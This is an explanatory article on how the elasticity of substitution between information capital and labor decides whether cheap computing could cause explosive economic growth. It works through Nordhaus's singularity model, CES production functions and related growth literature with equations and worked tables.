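# The elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor as a condition for explosive growth

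## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another, such as clerks with software. Economists have used it since the 1930s to explain how income divides between workers and the owners of capital. It also bears on the newer question of what determines whether the very rapid fall in the price of computing since the Second World War speeds up growth in the whole economy.

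In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The performance a dollar buys in finished AI systems has grown even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard AI tests falls each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level.

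Economic growth has shown nothing comparable. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the fall in computing costs slowed only from the mid-2010s, about a decade after productivity growth had weakened in many countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) notes that machines compute about a hundred billion times faster than in the 1940s, yet growth has not accelerated and may have declined.

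Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether advances in computation and AI will bring the economy to a point after which growth accelerates sharply. His answer depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between information capital (produced equipment and software that process information) and all other inputs is above one.

### Output, marginal products and shares

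A production function is a formula that gives output for any quantities of inputs. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. Suppose ten clerks at ten workstations in a bookkeeping office finish 100 tax returns a week, and that an eleventh clerk would add six returns while an eleventh workstation would add four. The marginal product of labor is then six returns a week, and the marginal product of workstations is four.

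If offices compete for clerks, the weekly wage settles at the value of six returns, because a rival would hire away anyone who earned less. By the same logic, the rent of a workstation settles at the value of four returns. Together, the clerks earn the value of 60 returns and the workstations earn the value of 40, which adds up to the week's output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, attribute this equality to constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling every input doubles output. An input's factor share is the part of income that goes to it, here 60 percent for labor and 40 percent for capital.

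An input's share of income matters for growth because it determines how much output rises when the input grows. Capital's share here is 0.4, so 1 percent more workstations (a tenth of a machine) yields 0.4 more returns, or 0.4 percent more output. If workstations took only 2 percent of income, the same increase would add 0.02 percent. The effect of cheap computing on total output therefore depends on how large computing's share is and on whether that share grows or shrinks as computing gets cheaper, which the elasticity of substitution determines.

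### The definition

Suppose that the rent of a workstation falls by one percent relative to the wage. To finish the same 100 returns at the lowest cost, the office will now want more workstations per clerk. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of workstations to clerks rises. With K for capital, L for labor, r for the rental price of capital and w for the wage:

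$$\sigma = \frac{d\ln(K/L)}{d\ln(w/r)} \quad \text{with output held fixed}$$

At σ = 0.5, a one percent change in relative prices moves the input ratio by half a percent, and at σ = 2 by two percent. Since competition keeps prices in line with marginal products, the ratio of marginal products can stand in for w/r. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* derives from this the form in which John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932, which holds under constant returns:

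$$\sigma = \frac{F_K F_L}{Y F_{KL}}$$

Here Y is output, F_K and F_L are the marginal products, and F_KL is the amount by which one more unit of labor raises the marginal product of capital. If each extra clerk makes the workstations much more useful, F_KL is large and σ is small, which means the two inputs are poor substitutes. With two inputs, σ is also symmetric, so it is the same whether capital replaces labor or labor replaces capital.

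A single office can substitute one input for another only by changing how it works. In a whole economy, buyers can also switch to products that use a lot of the cheaper input, and inventors have a reason to look for new ways to use it. A country's σ can therefore differ from the σ of any workplace in it.

With three or more inputs, there is no single σ. Cheaper computers change the use of clerks, office space and electricity at once, and economists have several ways of isolating the effect on one pair. HET Website describes two, the Allen and Morishima elasticities, and notes that the same pair of inputs can be complements by Allen's measure and substitutes by Morishima's. The simplest growth models avoid the problem by grouping all inputs into two bundles, so a reader needs to know what each contains.

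### The CES production function

In general σ can change as the mix of inputs changes. An office with one workstation for every five clerks may find substitution easy, and the same office with five workstations per clerk may find it nearly impossible. Most work on growth assumes this away with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, in which σ is the same at every input mix. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961, as *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts. With two inputs and constant returns it reads:

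$$Y = \left[a(AK)^{\rho} + (1-a)(BL)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

A and B are the productivity levels of capital and labor, and a is a fixed weight between zero and one. AK is effective capital, so a workstation that does the work of two old ones counts as two. Economists call a rise in A capital-augmenting technical change. BL is effective labor, measured the same way. The exponent ρ expresses σ on a different scale. It is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one, and positive when σ is above one.

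Three special cases have simpler formulas.

- At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and Y = min(AK, BL). Trammell and Korinek's example is bicycle frames and wheels: a third wheel adds nothing without a second frame.
- At σ = 1 the function becomes Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), known as Cobb-Douglas. Capital's share is always a.
- At infinite σ the inputs are perfect substitutes, and Y = aAK + (1−a)BL. Producers buy only whichever input costs less per unit of output, and use both only if the two cost the same.

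Whether σ exceeds one also determines whether production needs both inputs. Trammell and Korinek note that output requires some of each when σ is one or less. If σ is above one, workstations could finish some returns without any clerks.

### The share rule

Capital's share is the quantity of capital times its marginal product, divided by output. Differentiating the CES function with respect to K gives the marginal product, and multiplying by K/Y gives

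$$s_K = a\left(\frac{AK}{Y}\right)^{\rho}, \qquad s_L = (1-a)\left(\frac{BL}{Y}\right)^{\rho}$$

for capital and labor. Dividing one by the other removes output:

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{AK}{BL}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

When capital becomes one percent more plentiful relative to labor, its relative price has to fall by 1/σ percent before producers will use all of it. Capital's earnings relative to labor's are relative price times relative quantity, so they change by 1 − 1/σ percent, which equals the exponent (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 0.5, a one percent increase in capital's relative quantity lowers its relative price by two percent, so its earnings relative to labor's fall by one percent.

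If effective capital doubles while effective labor stays fixed, then at σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the ratio of capital's share to labor's share halves. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and the ratio does not change. At σ = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2 and the ratio rises by about 15 percent, since 2 to the power 0.2 is 1.149. The table extends this calculation, starting from a capital share of one third, roughly its historical level in developed countries.

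| σ | Ratio of shares after one doubling | Capital's share after one doubling | Capital's share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.50 | 20% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | × 0.84 | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | × 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.25 | × 1.15 | 36% | 67% |
| 2 | × 1.41 | 41% | 94% |
| infinite | × 2 | 50% | 99.8% |

Ten doublings would take about 17 years at the pace Epoch AI measured for chip performance per dollar. In the rows for 0.8 and 1.25, capital's share of income differs by six or seven percentage points after one doubling, a gap that other influences on factor shares could easily hide. After ten doublings, capital takes a twelfth of income in one economy and two thirds in the other. An error of a few tenths in an estimate of σ therefore hardly matters for next year's national accounts, but it can reverse a long-run forecast if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of one.

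The rule concerns effective capital relative to effective labor, so it applies equally whether firms buy more machines or each machine improves. If effective capital and effective labor both double, the shares do not change, whatever σ is.

Hicks had already stated the rule in words. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives a version it calls the standard proposition, in which the faster-growing input gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one. The Cobb-Douglas function fixes σ at one, so neither input gains share by growing faster. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on automation, points out that early growth theory relied on this function and so ruled out by construction that new technology could favor capital at labor's expense.

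### Gross substitutes and gross complements

Economists call two inputs gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. When one of two gross substitutes becomes cheaper, producers buy so much more of it that its share of cost rises. If the inputs are gross complements, producers buy only a little more of the cheaper one, and its share falls. The same applies to consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of a gross complement to other goods, because people spent a larger part of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory-made and handmade goods are gross substitutes, and spending moved toward factory goods as they became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

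Economic models of AI now use these terms too. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labor markets in developing countries, treats the elasticity of substitution between imported AI capital and formally employed workers as its key parameter, and notes that existing estimates are for traditional capital.

In the two-input model, workers need not lose when capital becomes abundant, even if it is a substitute for labor. Labor's share falls when σ is above one, but workers' total pay can still rise because output grows. With σ = 2 and the table's starting point, doubling effective capital cuts labor's share from 67 to 59 percent but raises output by 30 percent, so workers' total pay rises by 14 percent. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later, rewritten version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that capital accumulation raises wages in this model unless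 capital and labor are perfect substitutes. Wages can still fall if technical change makes labor less productive, for instance when owners move equipment away from workers and into fully automated production.

### Three things that "explosive growth" can mean

Authors use "explosive" for three kinds of growth path, and the condition on σ can differ from one to another.

Steady exponential growth, in which output grows at a constant rate, can count as explosive if the rate is high enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level, or growth of about 30 percent. They compare output with its previous peak so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. An economy that grew at a constant 35 percent a year would meet this definition.

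In accelerating growth the rate itself keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call the case in which it rises without bound, but is finite at every date, a "Type I" growth explosion. Their "Type II" explosion reaches infinite output at a finite date. The usual source of a Type II path is an equation in which output feeds back on itself more than proportionally:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^{c}, \qquad c > 1$$

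Mathematicians call the resulting path hyperbolic. When c = 2, the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

The paths look similar at first. Suppose three economies all start at 3 percent growth. The first keeps growing at that rate. In the second, the growth rate itself rises by 3 percent a year, so it is about 3.1 percent after one year. The third follows the equation above with c = 2. After 30 years, output has multiplied by about 2.5 in the first economy, 4.3 in the second and 10 in the third. Output in the third becomes infinite a little over three years later.

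No real economy can do that, and Trammell and Korinek add that physics also rules out endless exponential growth. They read all such results as claims that growth might resemble one of these paths for some time, until something such as land or energy constrains it.

Erdil and Besiroglu's paper uses more than one meaning of explosive growth. In one model, investment builds AI workers while technology stays fixed, and growth settles at a constant rate, which is above 30 percent if AI workers are cheap enough. Another model adds research and produces hyperbolic growth. In Nordhaus's economic singularity, the growth rate rises without bound but remains finite at every date. For practical purposes, he dates the singularity from the point where growth passes 20 percent a year.

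## Nordhaus's growth model and why one is the threshold

Nordhaus circulated his paper on the economic singularity in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He used the same growth model and simulation in the 2015 and 2017 drafts, but changed his answer on whether a shift in what consumers buy could by itself cause a singularity.

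The model builds on the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but would not greatly speed up productivity growth. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus doubts that both can be true. Simon had assumed that capital's share of income stays nearly constant, so he could not address the case in which capital improves quickly and its share rises.

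### The equations

The economy makes a single good from information capital K and labor L. Households consume part of it and save a constant fraction s, which becomes new information capital. A fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. In symbols:

$$Y = F(AK, L), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

A, the productivity of information capital, rises at a constant rate h and is the only source of technological progress. Labor grows at a constant rate n.

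In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus uses labor, L, to mean every input except information capital, so it includes workers, buildings, ordinary machines, energy and land. The model's σ is therefore the elasticity of substitution between information capital and all those inputs together, which may differ from the elasticity between all capital and workers.

The model also leaves out labor-augmenting progress, which makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 2 percent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. One can include it by reading n as the growth rate of effective labor.

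Output grows at the average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their shares. With α for capital's share and g for a growth rate, this gives

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(h + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,n, \qquad g_K = \frac{sY}{K} - \delta$$

Because A keeps rising, effective capital outgrows labor in all three cases below. By the share rule, α then falls if σ is below one, stays constant if σ equals one, and rises if σ is above one.

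### Below one: growth per person stops

When σ is below one, α tends to zero. The first term of the growth equation vanishes and g_Y tends to n, so output per person stops growing even though computers keep improving at rate h.

The CES function also gives the level at which output per person stops. If capital's share is α₀ today, abundant information capital can multiply output per person by at most

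$$(1-\alpha_0)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With a share of 10 percent and σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.11, so free and infinitely fast computers would make people 11 percent richer. At σ = 0.8, the limit is 1.52. Both drafts conclude that when σ is below one, progress in information technology eventually becomes irrelevant to the economy.

### At one: growth is constant

When σ equals one, α never changes. Capital and output must then grow at the same rate in the long run. If capital grew faster, the ratio Y/K would fall, each unit of capital would yield less saving, and capital would slow down until the two rates matched. Setting both equal to g gives

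$$g = \alpha(h+g) + (1-\alpha)n$$
$$(1-\alpha)\,g = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)n$$
$$g = n + \frac{\alpha h}{1-\alpha}$$

With constant labor, h at 10 percent and a capital share of 10 percent, output grows 1.1 percent a year. Better machines directly contribute 1 percentage point of that, and the remaining 0.1 comes from the additional capital that people buy with the extra output. The saving rate does not appear in the formula because, in this case, saving more raises the level of output but does not change its long-run growth rate.

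Counting ordinary capital as labor makes this figure somewhat too low, because firms can build more of that capital too. If ordinary capital earned 30 percent of income and grew along with output, the denominator would be 0.6 instead of 0.9, and growth would still be constant, but at 1.7 percent.

### Above one: growth accelerates

When σ is above one, α tends to one. Output per unit of effective capital, Y/(AK), falls at first as machines become plentiful relative to labor. But it cannot fall below a floor, which is what the machines would produce with no labor at all. For the CES function the floor is

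$$c = a^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where a is the fixed weight on capital. At σ = 1 or below there is no such floor, and Y/(AK) heads for zero because machines without labor produce nothing. This is why the threshold lies at exactly one. Above it, diminishing returns to information capital run out, and from then on each unit of effective capital adds a fixed amount of output.

Once labor's contribution is negligible, output is close to cAK. Capital then grows at scA − δ, and since A grows exponentially from its starting level A₀,

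$$g_Y = h - \delta + s\,c\,A_0\,e^{ht}$$

The first two terms are constant, while the last grows at rate h forever. Better machines yield more output, a fixed fraction of that output becomes more machines, and those machines are better still. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post about the 2015 draft from economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

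Growth without limit still leaves output finite at every date. Adding up the growth rates from time zero gives

$$\ln Y(t) = \ln Y(0) + (h-\delta)\,t + \frac{s\,c\,A_0}{h}\left(e^{ht}-1\right)$$

and the right-hand side is a finite number for any t. If h is 10 percent, the accelerating term doubles about every seven years, and it goes on taking seven years however rich the economy gets. For a hyperbolic path, higher output would have to speed up the improvement of A, but Nordhaus sets h from outside the model. Trammell and Korinek get the same shape, an exponential inside an exponential, for an investor's accumulated returns when machines and labor are perfect substitutes.

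The result depends on two conditions. First, σ has to stay above one by some margin as information capital becomes abundant. If the elasticity is 1.25 at today's mix of inputs but later falls to one, growth would be constant. Second, A has to keep rising. Nordhaus adds in the 2017 draft that the result is the same as long as effective capital grows faster than labor, which is slightly too broad. If A were constant and saving alone made capital outgrow labor, growth would settle at scA − δ, a rate that could be high but would not rise.

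### The simulation

Nordhaus found the third case surprising, so he tested it numerically. In both drafts he sets σ at 1.25 and h at 10 percent, with constant labor. Growth rises slowly for decades, then exceeds 200 percent a year, the top of the chart, after about 70 years. It passes his threshold of 20 percent a year when capital's share of income crosses 80 percent.

Neither draft gives the saving rate or capital's starting share. An endnote to the 2017 draft refers only to a spreadsheet, which Nordhaus later deposited in the archive *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). But the starting share can be estimated roughly from the chart. If saving initially adds between 6 and 20 percent a year to the capital stock, before depreciation, capital's starting share must be between about a third and 45 percent for growth to explode when the chart shows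 it does.

That is close to the share of *all* capital in national income, and far above the share of information capital. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus puts information equipment and intellectual property together at about a tenth of the private capital stock in 2012. The 70-year figure therefore applies to an economy in which every kind of capital, including office buildings, improves by 10 percent a year. If only computers and software improve, the same process starts from a much smaller share of income.

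The 80 percent marker follows from the growth equation. With α at 0.8 and h at 10 percent, output grows 20 percent a year when the capital stock grows 15 percent, since 0.8 × (10 + 15) = 20. The marker depends on that value of h, because with h at 5 percent, an economy whose growth had built up gradually could reach an 80 percent share while growing less than 20 percent a year. Both drafts also apply the marker to information capital's share of the capital stock, which is different from capital's share of income.

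### How far above one

The distance between σ and one has no effect on where the economy ends up, but it decides how long the journey takes. For capital's share to go from 10 to 80 percent, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise from 1/9 to 4, which is a factor of 36. By the share rule, effective capital per worker must then grow by a factor of

$$36^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The exponent is 2 at σ = 2, 5 at σ = 1.25 and 21 at σ = 1.05.

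The model also turns this into years. Capital's share depends only on AK/Y, and A grows at a known rate, so the time it takes the share to go from α₀ to α₁ is

$$t = \frac{1}{h}\left[\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0} + \ln\frac{(Y/K)_1}{(Y/K)_0}\right]$$

The table applies both formulas with h at 10 percent, constant labor and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year. Saving is just high enough for capital and output to both grow at 1.1 percent a year at the start.

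| σ | Growth in effective capital per worker needed | Years until capital's share is 80% | Output growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,300-fold | 52 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 47,000-fold | 75 | 21% |
| 1.25 | 60 million-fold | 118 | 25% |
| 1.1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷-fold | 245 | 30% |
| 1.05 | 4.8 × 10³²-fold | 455 | 34% |

Values of 1.05 and 2 for σ both meet the condition for a singularity, but the predicted singularities are four centuries apart. At σ = 1.05, the floor on machines' productivity is 10⁻²¹ of the starting level of output per unit of effective capital, and A has to make up the gap between the floor and the starting level before machines can sustain growth on their own. At σ = 2, the floor is a hundredth of the starting level.

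The last column shows that the 80 percent marker also works fairly well for other values of σ. Growth at that point is higher when σ is close to one because the capital stock has had more time to catch up with the rising productivity of machines.

In the row for an elasticity of 1.25, growth is only 3.3 percent after 50 years, and capital's share is 26 percent. An observer during that period would see unremarkable growth and a slowly rising capital share. Growth reaches 12 percent after a century and passes 20 percent around year 113, when capital's share is about 75 percent. Starting with a capital share of 3 percent instead of 10 would delay the acceleration by about 60 years.

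Saving matters much less than σ. In the final stage, doubling the saving rate has the same effect as doubling A, and A doubles in about seven years anyway if it improves by 10 percent a year.

The speed of improvement, by contrast, matters a lot. The first term of the formula accounts for 104 of the 118 years at σ = 1.25, and it is inversely proportional to h. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. If h were 50 percent, those 104 years would become 21. But cheaper computation is only part of what makes a computer system more productive, and in the same draft the price of information-processing equipment falls by only about 10 percent a year relative to other consumption. The model needs the rate at which equipment and software together become more productive, which is much harder to observe than the price of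 a computation.

### Wages

Labor's share of income vanishes in the simulation while wages soar. By year 80 they are growing 200 percent a year.

In the CES function with constant labor, the wage is proportional to output raised to the power 1/σ. Wages therefore grow at 1/σ times the rate of output, or 80 percent of it when σ is 1.25 and half of it when σ is 2. A higher σ brings the singularity sooner, but workers receive a smaller share of the growth.

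These results assume one kind of labor. In both drafts, Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital substitutes perfectly for unskilled workers and imperfectly for skilled ones. The unskilled wage then falls in line with the price of computing, while skilled wages soar as in the simulation. He compares unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until calculating machines arrived.

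Nordhaus also considers the reverse case, in which computers replace doctors and professors but not manual workers. Skilled workers then move into unskilled jobs until everyone does the same kind of work, and the labor market becomes more equal than in the first version.

### The return on capital

In both drafts, Nordhaus writes that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, but this does not fit the model. He connects the claim with John Maynard Keynes, who expected capital to become so plentiful that its owners would earn almost nothing.

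The return on a unit of capital is its marginal product, αY/K, less depreciation. When σ is below one, Y/K settles at a constant while α goes to zero, so the marginal product goes to zero. Keynes expected this outcome, and Nordhaus assigns Keynes's scenario to this case. When σ is one, α and Y/K are both constant in the long run, and so is the return. When σ is above one, α rises toward one and Y/K eventually rises with A, so the marginal product grows without limit. In the table's row for σ = 1.25, the marginal product is 34 times its starting value when capital's share reaches 80 percent.

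The conclusion holds whether or not improvements reach old machines. If only new machines improve, owners lose h a year to obsolescence, but that loss is constant while the marginal product keeps rising.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same result for perfect substitutes, where the interest rate has to match the rising return on capital. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators updated monthly, therefore treats higher real interest rates as a sign that explosive growth is approaching. A reader who took the remark in the drafts literally would look for lower rates instead.

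In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus also writes that the economist Thomas Piketty's condition for growing inequality, a return on capital above the economy's growth rate, "definitely will not hold". The condition eventually does hold in the model, because the return tends to cA − δ and growth to h − δ + scA. The gap between them is (1 − s)cA − h, which turns positive and then widens as A rises. The 2017 draft omits the remark.

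The ratio of capital to output is a less clear-cut indicator. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus expects effective capital to rise ever faster relative to output as the singularity approaches. Stanford Digital Economy Lab omits the ratio, arguing that it would fall because each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more. The two positions concern different stages and different units of capital. At σ = 1.25, the ratio of effective capital to output, AK/Y, rises about 33,000-fold while capital's share goes from 10 to 80 percent, and at most threefold after that. K/Y, which counts an improved machine as one machine, falls toward zero.

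### Substitution by consumers

Nordhaus models substitution by consumers separately from substitution in production. The consumer model is based on Baumol's cost disease, an idea the economist William Baumol developed in the 1960s. In some industries, such as the performing arts, productivity hardly grows, but wages have to keep up with the rest of the economy. These industries' prices therefore rise relative to those of other industries. If people keep buying nearly as much from them, they take up a growing share of all spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

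Nordhaus's version has two goods, information and handicrafts. The same input makes both, and its productivity grows at a rate h₁ in information and a lower rate h₂ in handicrafts. The elasticity of substitution σ now describes consumers' choice between the two goods. Total consumption grows at the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by each good's share of spending, and the ratio of information's share to that of handicrafts grows at the rate

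$$(\sigma - 1)(h_1 - h_2)$$

If σ is below one, handicrafts come to dominate spending and growth falls toward h₂. If σ is above one, information comes to dominate spending and growth rises toward h₁. Nordhaus calls this reversal of the cost disease "cost euphoria".

Growth speeds up slowly in Nordhaus's example, which appears in both drafts and assumes that σ is 1.25 and that computers get 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. Computers' share of spending rises from 2 to 2.6 percent over a decade, which raises consumption growth from 1.20 to 1.26 percent a year. At that pace, the share would take about 210 years to reach 80 percent.

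In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus writes that a singularity can arise from either the demand side or the supply side. By 2017 he had concluded that unbounded growth requires elastic substitution in production and that elastic demand alone is not enough. The equations support the later position, because consumption growth is a weighted average of h₁ and h₂ and so can never exceed h₁. If information goods improve by 10 percent a year, consumption growth approaches 10 percent.

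The supply-side and demand-side models differ in how the economy uses cheap information. In the supply-side model, information is an input that the economy can make more of, so extra output adds to the economy's capacity to produce. In the demand-side model, people only consume it. Both goods are made from an input that grows at a rate set outside the model, and no amount of cheap information adds to that input.

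## When an elasticity above one is not enough

Growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model because computers keep improving and the model has only two inputs. Even with σ above one, growth can settle at a constant rate or end if computers stop improving or if production also needs an input that information capital cannot replace.

### Growth from saving alone

Suppose that A stops rising, so the economy can only add more machines of the same quality. The capital stock then grows at sY/K − δ and labor grows at n. Output per person keeps rising only while capital outgrows labor. Each addition to capital lowers Y/K, but with σ above one Y/K cannot fall below the floor c, so growth per person continues forever if

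$$s\,c > \delta + n$$

People have to save enough of what a machine produces without labor to cover its wear and tear and equip new workers.

To put numbers on c, economists anchor the CES function to a base year. If capital starts with a share α₀ of income and v is the starting ratio of capital to annual output, the floor is

$$c = \frac{1}{v}\,\alpha_0^{\,\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and earns 40 percent of income. People save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and labor is constant. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes (infinite σ), c is 0.4/3, or 13.3 percent. A quarter of that is 3.3 percent of the capital stock, less than the 5 percent that wears out, so growth still stops.

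| σ | Floor on output per unit of capital | Saving at the floor, as a share of capital | Saving rate needed for endless growth | Total rise in output before growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none is enough | 41% |
| 1.25 | 0.3% | 0.1% | more than all output | 45% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 94% | 54% |
| infinite | 13.3% | 3.3% | 37.5% | 80% |

The last column shows that σ matters little when the condition fails. In every row, the capital stock stops growing once it is worth five years of output, and a higher σ only makes the economy somewhat richer at that point.

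The result dates back to Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), which works out an example with σ = 2 in which output per person grows without limit if the economy saves enough and its capital is productive enough. John Pitchford extended this to other values of σ in an article that Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004) included in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. Solow measures output net of depreciation and Pitchford leaves depreciation out, so their condition is sc > n. With constant labor, any σ above one would meet it. The condition in the example above is so demanding because it includes depreciation.

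One can also solve the condition for σ, as de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, does. His formula omits depreciation and the starting capital-output ratio. With both included, it becomes

$$\sigma > \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\ln \alpha_0}{\ln\left[\,s/(v(\delta+n))\,\right]}}$$

If people in the example saved 50 percent of output, σ would have to exceed 4.2. A finite threshold exists only if sα₀/v is greater than δ + n, where α₀/v is today's return on capital before depreciation. Checking this condition does not require an estimate of σ. If the saving rate times today's gross return does not exceed the depreciation rate plus labor growth, no degree of substitution will make saving alone sufficient.

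De La Grandville puts the observed range of σ at 0.8 to 1.2. At 1.2, the floor in the example is 0.14 percent, so depreciation would eventually exceed investment even if people saved everything they produced.

Research on automation has since taken up the same result. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) credit Steigum (2011) and Prettner with showing that capital accumulation alone can sustain growth when capital and labor are gross substitutes. For the threshold elasticity, they cite work by Lankisch, Prettner and Prskawetz, whose *Robots and the skill premium* (2017) applies a model of automation to wage inequality. They say the threshold can lie anywhere between one and infinity, depending on the other parameters. The example also shows that for some plausible parameters there is no threshold.

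### Steady growth, not acceleration

When the condition holds, output eventually grows at the constant rate sc − δ. Pitchford found that this is the lowest growth rate on the path, which remains true with depreciation. Growth slows toward this rate because Y/K keeps falling. With perfect substitutes and a saving rate of 50 percent, output growth in the example starts at 4.7 percent a year and slows toward 1.7 percent. Saving and easy substitution therefore cannot by themselves explain an acceleration.

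With an elasticity above one, a higher saving rate can raise the long-run growth rate, which it cannot do at σ = 1. Faster population growth lowers growth per person, since more of the new capital goes to equipping new workers. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, finds perpetual growth without technical progress and this negative effect of population growth.

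A constant growth rate can still be very high. Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can do all essential tasks, output growth could rise toward the growth rate of computing hardware, which they say has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. Growth at that rate would be roughly ten times the usual rate for world output, and it might or might not meet Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

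Technical progress relaxes the condition by raising the floor. In the example with 25 percent saving, A must reach 1.5 times its initial level before saving alone can sustain growth with perfect substitutes, 3.75 times at σ = 2, and 59 times at σ = 1.25. If A improves by 10 percent a year, this takes about 4, 13 and 41 years. A keeps rising in Nordhaus's model, so the condition eventually holds and growth accelerates afterwards. If A stopped rising at year 30 with σ at 1.25, the condition would not yet be met and growth would eventually stop.

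Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, find a similar threshold in a model without saving, where industries buy inputs from one another. With σ above one in every industry, prices can fall to zero relative to wages, but only after productivity has risen far enough. In one of their two-industry examples, where σ is 1.5, both industries have to become 67 percent more productive before prices reach zero if each spends 77 percent of its costs on the other's product.

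Nakano and Nishimura trace this outcome to the unlimited substitution that the CES function allows. The floor c requires the same caution because it describes production with almost no labor. Economists estimate σ in economies where labor earns more than half of income, so they have no data on whether substitution would remain as easy once labor earned 5 percent.

### Two kinds of capital

A company that replaces its clerks with software still needs offices, delivery vans and power lines. Economists represent this with a nested production function. It combines some inputs into a bundle, then combines that bundle with the remaining inputs, using a separate elasticity at each step.

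Let K be information capital and M ordinary capital, meaning buildings and ordinary machines. Information capital and labor together produce work, N, and the economy needs both work and ordinary capital to make output:

$$N = \left[a(AK)^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad Y = G(M, N)$$

Information capital replaces labor easily, so σ, the elasticity corresponding to ρ, is above one. G is another CES function, and its elasticity, σ_M, measures how easily work can replace ordinary capital. Suppose σ_M is below one, A keeps rising and M does not improve.

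Work then becomes abundant, since machines can do all of it and the machines keep getting better. But abundant work can raise the output of each building only so far. If m₀ is ordinary capital's starting share of income and v is now the starting ratio of ordinary capital to output, output per unit of ordinary capital rises to a ceiling of

$$\frac{Y}{M} \;\to\; \frac{1}{v}\,m_0^{\,\sigma_M/(\sigma_M-1)}$$

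From then on, output can grow only as fast as the stock of ordinary capital. Information capital has become so productive that it needs a vanishing part of saving, and nearly everything else people save goes into buildings and machines. Growth settles at

$$g_Y \;\to\; \frac{s}{v}\,m_0^{\,\sigma_M/(\sigma_M-1)} - \delta$$

Neither the productivity of computers nor the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor appears in this formula. They affect only how soon the economy reaches the state it describes.

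With the earlier numbers (a share of 40 percent, a ratio of three, saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent), growth settles at 3.3 percent a year if work and ordinary capital combine in fixed proportions (σ_M = 0), 5.5 percent if σ_M is 0.2, and 15.8 percent if σ_M is 0.5. At σ_M = 0.8, the formula gives 320 percent. A bottleneck in ordinary capital therefore prevents growth from accelerating forever, but it prevents very high growth rates only if σ_M is quite low.

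If ordinary capital does improve, the ceiling rises with it. Growth then accelerates, but only as fast as buildings and machines improve. If they improve by 1 percent a year, the first term of the formula takes 70 years to double.

An elasticity of exactly one between work and ordinary capital is enough to restore full acceleration. The rule for labor is different because people can build more offices and vans but not more workers. Once machines do all the work, doubling both kinds of capital doubles output, so returns to capital as a whole no longer diminish and every improvement in A adds to growth.

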